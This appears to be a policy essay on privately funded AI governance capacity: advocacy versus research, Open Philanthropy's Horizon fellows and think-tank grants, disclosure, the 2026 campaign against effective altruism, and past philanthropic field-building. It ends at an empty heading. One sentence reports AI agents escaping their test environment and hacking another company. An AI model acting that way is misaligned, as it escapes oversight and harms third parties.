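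The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, chooses the project first and then looks for someone to lead it. In January 2026, IFP opened a new call through *The Launch Sequence* for projects that would prepare the world for advanced AI. People can propose a project without offering to run it. IFP pays $10,000 for a proposal it publishes, and $1,000 bounties for successful referrals and for new ideas that it later publishes. It helps turn the proposal into a plan, introduces the author to donors and helps recruit a leader. It also keeps a database of people who would like to start or join a project but have no particular project in mind.

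This helps people who can offer only an idea or only the ability to carry one out, when a grant application normally requires both. An official may know exactly which test or database is missing but be unable to leave her job, while an experienced manager may be free to build it but not know that anyone needs it. Under IFP's method, however, a recruited leader may care less about the project, or feel bound to a plan that has stopped making sense. Capecchi succeeded because he ignored the reviewers' advice about which project to pursue. IFP seems to recognise the problem, since it especially wants proposals from people who plan to lead the work themselves.

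### Researchers and campaigners

Jason Green-Lowe argues that the field has too many researchers and too few people pressing for laws. He was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety legislation. In 2025 he published seven posts on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *An Activist View of AI Governance*. The first was an appeal for donations, because CAIP had lost its usual funding, and the organisation closed soon afterwards. Green-Lowe therefore had an interest in the question and some reason to resent the funders, but neither makes his argument wrong.

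Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers on AI governance in the United States and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He kept the list of names semi-private, so outsiders can't easily check it. He also classified people largely by job title, so a "policy analyst" who spends most of her week briefing congressional staff counts as a researcher. He considered this problem and estimated that the ratio would still be nearly three to one if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy.

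He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can save a thousand builders a lot of work, but if only two people are building houses, neither should spend the year surveying. The same reasoning applies to AI governance. In an example with invented numbers, there are 150 researchers and 50 advocates, and each researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective. The advocates then achieve as much as 50 × 2.5 = 125 would without any research. If 50 of the researchers became advocates, the total would rise to 100 × 2 = 200. The best split is 150 advocates and 50 researchers, which gives 150 × 1.5 = 225.

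This assumes that each new advocate is as useful as the last. Green-Lowe himself guesses that the average congressional staff member has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so advocates may compete for the same meetings. More seriously, it leaves out the possibility that the law they campaign for would do harm.

Research can be worth a lot in that situation. If 150 advocates campaign for a law with a 55% chance of doing good and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, their expected effect is 150 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 15. Fifty advocates have the same expected effect if the law has a 65% chance of doing good, since 50 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 15. In this example, research that raises the chance of doing good from 55% to 65% is worth as much as 100 extra advocates.

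Green-Lowe thinks that researchers have already done enough of this work. He lists eleven policies that they have proposed, some of them years ago, but that nobody has drafted in detail or taken to Congress. The criticism is fair, because the field produces many papers and few bills. But any of these policies might do harm, as Muehlhauser warned about his own list in 2023. Drafting the bills would help show whether they would, because the drafter has to decide which companies a law covers and what happens if they disobey, and these decisions expose problems that a paper can leave vague.

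Some private donors already agree with Green-Lowe. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) explains one donor's decision to favour campaigns for laws that would pause or slow AI development. The donor thought there was a disturbingly high chance that someone would build AI more capable than people before researchers learned to control it.

Individual donors matter more here because of American tax law. Gifts to organisations that exist mainly to lobby are not tax-deductible, and many foundations can't make them. Direct advocacy gets perhaps 2.5% of AI safety spending, though the share could be from 1% to 15% because many grants are private.

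The new state laws on auditors also strengthen the case for funding campaigns, since non-profits pressed for them in both Illinois and California. However, the Illinois bill also had company support and might have passed anyway. These successes were in state legislatures, whereas Green-Lowe had argued for concentrating on Congress, which he thought was the only body powerful enough to overrule the largest AI companies and make its decisions last.

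### How funders judge a campaign

CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and persuaded three offices to accept its changes to draft bills. It cost roughly $2 million. Green-Lowe never found out whether funders thought this was a good return. Donors eventually said that other groups were more cost-effective, but couldn't or wouldn't explain what effects they were comparing or how they measured them.

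He wants funders to publish a scoring system, mark each application against it and explain in writing whenever they overrule the result. He had used such systems for five years to assess services for homeless people. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance.

At least two AI safety funders have used formal criteria, so Green-Lowe goes too far when he claims that such funders apply none. Open Philanthropy published six considerations, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those with a high enough average. Green-Lowe acknowledges both systems. He is more convincing when he argues that applicants couldn't tell how Open Philanthropy weighed its considerations,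 or learn from a single Long-Term Future Fund score what was wrong with their application.

A scoring system suits housing better than politics, because inspectors can count flats and almost everyone agrees that homeless people need them. If a funder gave points for meetings, a campaign could earn them by meeting many junior staff who had no influence. Green-Lowe would add points for the quality of the meetings, but someone with political experience would have to judge it. By his count, the five largest AI safety funders employed the equivalent of 19 researchers and only five political experts. Hiring more political experts might therefore improve funding decisions more than any scoring system would.

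CAIP's closure doesn't prove that funders were biased against campaigners. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but expressed doubts about CAIP's political skill. CAIP had also hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two founding members early. A funder who strongly favoured advocacy could still have preferred another group.

Written predictions would be a better test of bias than one group's rejection. Longview Philanthropy says it attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. It could also predict what the applicants it turns down would achieve if someone else funded them, and check those predictions two years later. If campaigners regularly did better than predicted and researchers did not, Green-Lowe would have much stronger evidence for his complaint.

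## The case that privately funded capacity is undue influence

When Green-Lowe's group lobbied Congress, the staff it met knew which laws it wanted. An office that hosts a fellow or asks a think tank for advice may know much less about the donor funding them. Since 2023, critics have argued that Open Philanthropy and its allies gained power over American AI policy by funding such fellows and think tanks.

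Critics disagree about what is wrong with privately funded capacity. Some think the money directs attention to the wrong dangers. Others believe it protects the largest AI companies, hides conflicts of interest, or serves a movement determined to slow American AI down. Each charge needs its own answer because one can be true without the others. For example, a donor could disclose every grant and still distort the agenda.

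### What Politico found

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon fellowship. The three senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. One Horizon fellow came straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers.

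The article also traced the funder's ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15.5 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend as RAND's head, Jason Matheny, saw fit. Matheny had joined Anthropic's five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust in September.

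The funder and the think tanks didn't dispute that these ties existed, only what they meant. The evidence on what the fellows did is thinner. Politico said they appeared to be helping to write AI bills, and pointed to a web page describing what fellows would do and to photographs of two fellows at a Senate forum. One senator's office replied that its fellow had little to do with AI policy. A Senate committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes AI research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. All of these offices had a reason to play down an outsider's role, so their answers are weak evidence.

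Open Philanthropy, like Horizon, denied selecting fellows for their views. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that ideological diversity was welcome and that applicants need not hold any particular worldview. The document shows that the funder's concerns were part of the first round of recruitment, though it doesn't prove that anyone tested applicants' beliefs.

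### Distant risks and present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the network's concern with speculative dangers would lead to the wrong policies. She wanted Congress to deal with biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, added that Congress gives technology so little attention that it might legislate on AI once and then move on. If so, time spent on human extinction would leave less for other problems with AI.

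RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other harms at the same time. They can, but the staff they advise may not have time for both. Green-Lowe estimates that one 20-minute briefing on bioweapons would use up most of the time a congressional staff member has for AI in a year. But a senator alarmed by the briefing might hire someone to work on AI full-time, and that person could also look into biased hiring software.

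Three years later, neither group of risks seems to have displaced the other in Washington. The government has largely trusted the technology industry to police itself, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), so neither side has got much of what it asked for.

Events have also made "speculative" a weaker criticism than it was in 2023. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and hacked another company. The Economist, in an editorial republished as Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, observed that many recent incidents resemble scenarios effective altruists described years earlier. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good, and many people who fund or study AI safety have ties to it. Its members'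 warnings deserve more respect after such incidents, but a donor who is right about a danger can still have too much influence over government policy on it.

### Who would gain from licences for developers

Raji's other objection was that licensing would entrench the largest companies, because only a few could meet the conditions. If compliance cost $5 million a year, for example, it would take 10% of revenue from a company that earns $50 million but 0.01% from one that earns $50 billion.

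Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the rules it had in mind would apply to the most advanced models. They would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems. This answers Raji's objection if the law has a suitable threshold, such as the revenue test in the Illinois law.

A threshold helps companies that stay small more than it helps a newcomer that wants to compete with the leaders. The newcomer would need a licence just as it became a serious rival, and it might wait months for one while the leaders kept selling. Licences for individuals usually reduce the number of people in an occupation, and a licence for developers could similarly reduce the number of companies. Illinois instead requires an audit, which a newcomer can arrange without needing permission to operate.

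The charge also implies that the network was helping companies it had ties to, and the evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to license developers, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed the idea because it looked like "picking winners". If the network was working for both companies, it was promoting a policy that one of them said it didn't want.

The objection appeals to conservatives too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open-source competition, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Sacks was arguing against restrictions on Chinese models, a topic Raji had not discussed, but both feared rules that would leave a few companies in charge.

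### Conflicts of interest and disclosure

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He described the fellowship as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That goes further than the evidence, since the money came from a foundation, which was linked to the industry through Moskovitz's investments and several personal relationships.

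Levine said that neither the funder nor its grantees sought profit, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. That promise removes the motive of personal gain, but it gives the philanthropy a stake in the company, because the funder's future grants would grow if Anthropic prospered and shrink if a rule hurt it.

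That problem is likely to grow. Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication hostile to effective altruism, predicts that well over $100 billion already pledged to philanthropy will become available if OpenAI and Anthropic go public at high enough share prices. Much of the money for overseeing AI companies could then come from people who got rich by owning shares in them. Even well-intentioned donors would find it awkward to pay for advice that could halve the value of their remaining shares.

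If Congress applied Stretton's rule literally, a Horizon fellow who knows about AI would have to work on something else, because Open Philanthropy has an interest in nearly all AI policy. An office could adopt a narrower rule and keep fellows away from any provision that distinguishes between a company their funder has invested in and that company's competitors.

David Skaggs, a former chairman of the Office of Congressional Ethics' board, asked for full disclosure. He suggested that using Horizon to pay the fellows looked like an attempt to mask their connection with Open Philanthropy. Lazzaro (2023) went further in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, writing that the funder was "covertly" exerting influence. Yet Politico got much of its information from Horizon's website, which published the fellows' biographies and placements.

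Even when a website discloses who funds a fellow, a senator reading that fellow's memo is unlikely to look it up. A line at the top of each memo naming the fellowship and its largest donor would be easy to add. Zwetsloot also didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current budget came from Open Philanthropy. A partial answer came in November 2025, when the Washington Examiner reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times its original seed funding.

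### The conservative charge of a coordinated network

The Washington Examiner's article was mainly about chip exports. Horizon's profiles of two fellows mentioned work on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the agency that administers the controls. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. The newspaper linked these facts to many effective altruists' support for export controls.

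The article did not establish that the fellow had any part in the bill, and Banks's office didn't reply when asked. A senator already worried about China would want a fellow who understood chips, and would probably introduce such a bill even without one. The article also contains evidence against a partisan plot. Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican offices and six Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken some. A source close to Horizon said the fellows disagreed about export controls, and some had published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments. Horizon told the newspaper that the host organisations direct all the fellows' work.

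Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that Sacks made a much larger claim that month, blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The sum is believable if it covers several years, since Coefficient alone committed $519 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and 2025. But a large budget is not evidence of a plot, and Coefficient's money also paid for laboratory research.

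The argument became a government campaign in September 2026. On 8 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon called for slower development. An activist who writes as DataRepublican recalls in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* that right-wing accounts on X wondered whether this was an organised campaign, traced the funding of non-profits such as the AI evaluator METR, and kept finding effective altruists. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that within a week the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

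A White House memo then attacked effective altruism as catastrophist, globalist and sectarian, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), which relied on a report by Axios. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes a complaint that effective altruists prefer saving "shrimp over families". These published fragments condemn a philosophy, but none of them identifies a grant made on condition that someone support a policy, or an official who acted on a donor's instructions.

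Maps of donors and grantees can make a network look more coordinated than it is. If one foundation supports 50 organisations and a map connects every pair that share a donor, it will show 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 links, even if none of the 50 has ever contacted another. To show coordination, an investigator would need evidence such as the same draft text appearing in several offices.

The nearest thing to such evidence is an email that Politico obtained. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, sent several policy groups a detailed proposal for licensing AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said that the proposal wasn't final and that Open Philanthropy's grants had no bearing on its recommendations. Researchers often circulate drafts privately, but Alstott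 had shown congressional staff a policy proposal that the public could not examine, while working for a think tank with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, a donor interested in the subject.

Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the administration's campaign against the movement as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to laws. If that was the aim, it hasn't obviously worked. She cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which is too many people for Horizon fellows to be the only source of the concern.

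Defenders of effective altruism have mostly responded to the charge that it is a cult. Their answers to that charge are good, but they don't explain why a foundation that buys mosquito nets should also pay for staff in the Senate. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to misinterpret them honestly, and that global health has received much more of its money than AI for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, welcomed the movement's lack of a leader. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement's founders, pointed to GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives (Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*).

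Critics on the left have a broader complaint. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy is useful to very rich people because it lets them present the pursuit of wealth and power as a moral duty. The objection is to anyone having so much money to spend on public questions, so better disclosure wouldn't answer it.

### What the campaign has cost so far

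The clearest case of someone losing a government job over such connections predates the September campaign. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, after four days in the job. SAN attributes the decision to his ties to Anthropic, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites reports that the reason was his earlier job there. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February because the company would not loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

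Burns's removal therefore had more to do with a quarrel with one company than with philanthropic funding. But it showed that the administration would turn away an AI expert because of his past associations, and it might next turn someone away for having a particular fellowship on their CV. That is a serious risk for anyone hoping to build a credential that government employers would trust.

Press coverage of the campaign identifies no Horizon fellow who lost a placement or think tank that lost access to officials. GovAI announced its permanent Washington office in November, two months after the attacks began. Robinson described the movement as "on an up" and pointed to attendance at its conference in New York in October.

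It may be too early to see the damage. Horizon will match its next class with offices in April and May 2027. Some of its earlier fellows went to the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House, where a manager may now hesitate to interview one, and outsiders wouldn't know if that happened. Horizon could make the effect visible by publishing the number of offers its fellows receive from the executive branch each year, alongside the number from Congress and think tanks.

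Access could also shift from federal agencies to Congress. Congressional offices choose their own fellows, so Horizon might place more people there if agencies stopped accepting them. Its fellows would then help write laws but have less to do with how agencies apply them.

### Whether money changes advice

The best evidence on donors and policy advice concerns companies. When an American federal agency proposes a rule, it invites public comments. Businesses and non-profits both respond, and the agency may regard the non-profits as independent of the businesses. *Hall of Mirrors* (Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments made between 2003 and 2016 with grants from companies' charitable foundations.

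They found that shortly after a company gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's own comments.

The first two results could arise because a non-profit changed its views to please a donor, or because a company gave money to a group that already agreed with it so that the group could afford to speak up. Either way, the agency receives what look like two independent opinions when one party has paid to have both heard. The study can't prove that the grants changed the final rules, because a company may support its allies on exactly the rules where its arguments are already doing well.

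A drug company earns more if a safety rule is weak, and its interest is obvious. Coefficient, a foundation with no product to sell, earns nothing from a law on AI audits apart from the indirect stake in Anthropic, so it has much less reason to want advice that it knows to be wrong. It may still want advice that agrees with its beliefs, and it may hold those beliefs more confidently than a company holds its lobbying position.

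The grantee's situation is much the same with either kind of donor. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was providing almost all of CSET's money in 2023, and a director with 50 salaries to pay will notice what such a funder cares about. CSET's spokeswoman said the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Even if so, the funder could still influence the work, because staff may avoid a topic without anyone telling them to.

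Open Philanthropy also had no need to pressure CSET, since it had backed Matheny partly because he shared its outlook. In that sense, its influence on CSET began before CSET published anything.

A donor can mislead officials without changing any adviser's mind, by picking advisers who already agree. Suppose a proposal is as likely to be good as bad, and any adviser judges it correctly 70% of the time. If three advisers reach their views independently and all support it, the chance that it is good is 0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If a donor has picked three advisers who always think alike, their agreement is no more evidence than one opinion, and the chance is still 70%. An official who doesn't know about the common donor will be far too confident in the proposal.

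Disclosure would help, but many think tanks disclose little. The Quincy Institute, itself a think tank with strong views on foreign policy, examined 50 leading American foreign policy think tanks in *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025) and found that 18 revealed nothing about their donors. CSET discloses far more than those 18, publishing a list of its donors in funding bands. The survey measured openness and sums of money, but didn't test whether donors had changed anyone's conclusions.

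Disclosure also doesn't always work as intended. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more if the estimates came out too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the volunteers didn't correct for it enough. The experiment differs greatly from the work of a Senate committee, where staff meet the same advisers repeatedly and can compare them with others. Even so, a committee that learns who funds a think tank should also consult someone with a different funder.

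Researchers could repeat the *Hall of Mirrors* study for AI. Federal agencies have published many responses to their requests for comment on AI policy, and Coefficient and Good Ventures have announced many grants. Researchers could compare what organisations wrote before and after their first grant with what similar unfunded organisations wrote over the same years. If only the grantees moved towards the funder's published views, that would be good evidence of influence. If they had held those views all along, the funder was selecting organisations that agreed with it.

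CSET planned more work on advanced AI after Open Philanthropy dropped off its donor list. If the funder's money had been keeping CSET focused on the subject, that focus should have faded. One case proves little, particularly since CSET's interim director used to work for Open Philanthropy, but it fits better with the funder having chosen an organization that already shared its interests than with the funder having pressured CSET.

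### More donors and other voices

If the problem is that one donor has too much power, having more donors should help. A think tank that gets all its money from one foundation may close if the foundation dislikes its findings. If eight foundations contribute equally, losing one costs it an eighth of its budget, so it can risk publishing findings that any one of them dislikes.

A group of foundations set up the European AI & Society Fund in 2020 to pool their money and support civil-society organisations working on AI policy in Europe. Pooling reduces the power of each foundation, and the grantees often care more about discrimination and surveillance than about extinction. But applicants still face a single selection process, so a group that the fund turns down loses its chance of support from every member at once. If eight foundations decided separately, the group would have eight chances.

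Some foundations have also spent about a decade funding what they call public interest technology, the training of technical people to work for governments and non-profits. The Ford Foundation has been a leading supporter. Bridgespan, a consultancy for non-profits, reviewed the decade's funding in August 2026. The foundations' aims differ from Open Philanthropy's, but they use some of the same methods, such as university programmes and fellowships in public offices. Anyone who objects to private funding for a senator's adviser on bioweapons should also object to it for an adviser on biased algorithms.

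Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network with the one that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had built in Washington, and called it "the same playbook". Schmidt has since become one of CSET's larger donors. CSET now depends less on any one person's money but still relies on wealthy donors.

Having several donors with different beliefs at least makes it easier for officials to hear disagreement. In September 2023, Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing in Congress about the harm AI already does to civil rights. Raji thought their loose alliance could not compete with a network that had more money and a common ideology. Humanity AI now supports work closer to her concerns, although its open call is small. Officials who heard both sides would still have to decide between them, and would decide better with their own experts.

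### Expertise inside the state

The American government's main effort to build such expertise is the testing centre that Burns briefly ran. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and this year it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The table compares that budget with some of the private sums.

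| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| US government's AI testing centre, per year | $10m |
| British counterpart, per year | about $80m |
| Good Ventures' gifts to Horizon in 2023 | $11.8m |
| Open Philanthropy's two grants to RAND in spring 2023 | $15.5m |
| Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2022 | nearly $69m |
| Coefficient's grant to the research organisation Resolution | $160m |

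The sums pay for different things, and lobbying money covers far more than AI. But a single philanthropic grant equals sixteen years of the centre's budget, which helps to explain why officials seek advice outside government. Zwetsloot wants permanent experts in government partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering officials, and the five companies' lobbying spending supports that reason.

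Public funding frees the centre from dependence on donors but exposes it to political pressure. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NDTV reports that the administration gave no reason. The centre then stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money.

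If a donor stops funding a think tank because it dislikes the conclusions, the think tank can look for another donor, but staff at a government centre have no other government to turn to. There is also more to gain by interfering with the centre's results, because companies and foreign officials treat them as the state's own judgement.

The state also cannot avoid the network altogether by hiring its own experts. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI. People who have spent years studying dangerous AI systems are likely to have worked for an AI company or taken a grant from a foundation concerned about them. If a government excludes all these people, it will have few experts to choose from. It could instead hire them, publish their past employers and funders, and ask people with other backgrounds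 to review their work.

A cheaper reform would be for the government to pay for the fellowships. At Horizon's middle rate, with all allowances, the 51 people whom Horizon and TechCongress expected to place in 2026 would cost about $7.8 million a year, less than the testing centre's budget. Publicly funding the fellows in Congress would meet Stretton's objection and still let each office choose and supervise its own fellow. These fellows would also be better protected than Burns was, since no single official could dismiss people who worked for dozens of members.

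## Whether philanthropists have built fields successfully before

Open Philanthropy's critics and defenders both assume that a rich donor can create a body of experts and change what governments do. Donors who prefer to fund campaigns are less sure that spending on experts makes much difference. Philanthropists have tried to build fields many times since the 1930s, and those attempts provide some evidence on the question.

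In 2017 Muehlhauser reviewed this history to guide Open Philanthropy's grants on AI. He looked for fields that resembled research on AI risks in mid-2016 and had useful histories. He concluded that funders had already tried most of the obvious ways to grow a young academic field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres, and that these methods "often work". He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases much more quickly.

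### Bioethics

Until the 1960s Americans regarded doctors as the authorities on medical ethics, but their main professional body, the American Medical Association, made little use of that authority. From 1903 until the 1970s it left each doctor to interpret its principles by his own conscience. Then heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated, raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on, and theologians and philosophers took them up instead.

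Philanthropists paid for much of the early work in bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation, two private donors and a federal agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities, helped to start the Hastings Center in 1969. The centre hired researchers, ran workshops and founded what became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown, the university that later housed CSET. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff wrote two of the most influential texts in the field, the Belmont Report and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

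Muehlhauser put the early funding for bioethics at $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools did. The teachers of these courses needed a textbook, and bioethicists had written one. Hospitals changed even faster. A survey published in 1983 found ethics committees in 4.3% of larger hospitals, but the figure reached 60% by 1985, after a presidential commission published a model law for setting them up.

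The new technology and the scandals might have produced all this without any grants. The historian Robert Baker partly answers this objection by comparing America with Europe, where medicine was changing in the same ways. British and Dutch medical societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained minor figures. The Dutch doctors' association, for instance, negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. New technology was therefore not enough, and bioethicists also needed doctors to leave medical ethics partly to them.

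Baker's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the grants from that of the opening, because America had both. Fox and Swazey, who wrote another history of the field, thought bioethics would probably have been "stillborn" without foundations and federal agencies. Muehlhauser more cautiously guessed that it would have grown much more slowly.

The change was not necessarily for the better. Early bioethicists tended to be more cautious than doctors about new treatments, and the laws and court decisions they influenced still have an outsized effect. If that caution delayed useful treatments, the donors funded some harm as well. A funder who enters a field early may set the outlook of a whole profession and can't easily change it later if it turns out to be wrong.

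### Geriatrics

The John A. Hartford Foundation entered a more established field and spent far more. By the early 1980s geriatrics, the medical care of old people, already had journals, textbooks and professional societies, but it was small for a country with so many people approaching old age. The foundation gave up nearly all its other work to expand it. By 2012 it had made 560 grants, worth $451 million in total, for research centres, doctorates, new curricula and the training of doctors, nurses and social workers. The foundation and its grantees also persuaded licensing agencies to put questions about old age in medical exams.

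Muehlhauser had little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the foundation's grants. But the US Veterans Administration may have done more for the field, and the ageing of the baby boomers would have increased demand for geriatricians anyway. He based his account of the grants mainly on one interview, supplemented by the foundation's own annual report. Some grants had disappointing results, and he found it hard to say how efficiently the foundation had spent its money.

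Hartford spent several times as much as the early funders of bioethics, even after adjusting for inflation, but it helped bring about a less dramatic change. Part of the difference is that training thousands of clinicians costs more than writing a textbook. Geriatrics also had to compete with other medical specialties for students, whereas bioethicists took over a subject that doctors had neglected.

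### Conservative lawyers and the Horowitz report

The conservative legal movement began as a reaction to a field that philanthropists had already helped to build. By 1976 the United States had more than 90 public interest law organisations, which sued on behalf of groups such as consumers and the poor. They employed over 600 lawyers, and the Ford Foundation supported many of the organisations, according to *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"* (Southworth, 2005). Conservatives responded with their own law firms. The Pacific Legal Foundation opened in California in 1973, and by 1978 there were six more, most of them in regional cities such as Atlanta, Denver and Kansas City.

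These firms took money from foundations and directly from companies, and mostly disappointed their donors. They spread their work across many subjects and were usually based far from Washington. They mainly filed briefs in other people's cases rather than bringing their own. The local businessmen who supported them believed in free markets but often changed sides when a regulation or subsidy helped their own companies.

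In the late 1970s Michael Horowitz, a conservative lawyer, persuaded the Scaife Foundation to pay for a study of the firms. In his report, which circulated among donors from 1980, he described most of their staff as "appallingly mediocre". He urged foundations to stop funding most of the firms and to support groups that specialised by issue, worked in Washington, depended less on business and recruited from the best law schools. Lewis Powell, soon to join the Supreme Court, had urged business to fight in the courts in a famous memo of 1971. In *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement*, Daley (2024) gives Horowitz's report more credit than Powell's memo for the movement's success.

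The donors took the advice, and in the 1980s they withdrew support from many of the older groups. Officers at the Olin, Scaife and Smith Richardson foundations also began to coordinate their grants. Two newer groups, the Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991), took important cases to the Supreme Court and won some. Steven Teles, the movement's historian, found that none of the older groups had come close to this record.

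The earlier money wasn't entirely wasted, though, because the early firms trained people who did better elsewhere. Southworth notes that the founders of the Institute for Justice had worked at the Mountain States Legal Foundation, one of the regional firms, and that the founders of the Center for Individual Rights had encountered the same kind of work at the Washington Legal Foundation, another group of the 1970s. A donor who counted only the early firms' victories would have missed this training.

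The Olin Foundation had more immediate success inside universities. Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. From 1985 to 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other law schools wanted them, and Olin paid for programmes or centres at eight more universities between 1986 and 1989. Teles judged law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law of the previous thirty years.

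The idea might have spread without Olin, because it gave scholars so much to do. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered articles that a major law review accepted four days after he thought of them. The wider movement also had support in government. Heilbrunn (2010), reviewing Teles's book, recounts that the Reagan administration and the judges it appointed hired all the founders of the Federalist Society, the conservative lawyers' network. Ambitious young lawyers could see that open conservatism would now help their careers. Even so, Teles thought in 2008 that the Society had brought competition to the legal profession without becoming its new establishment.

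### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

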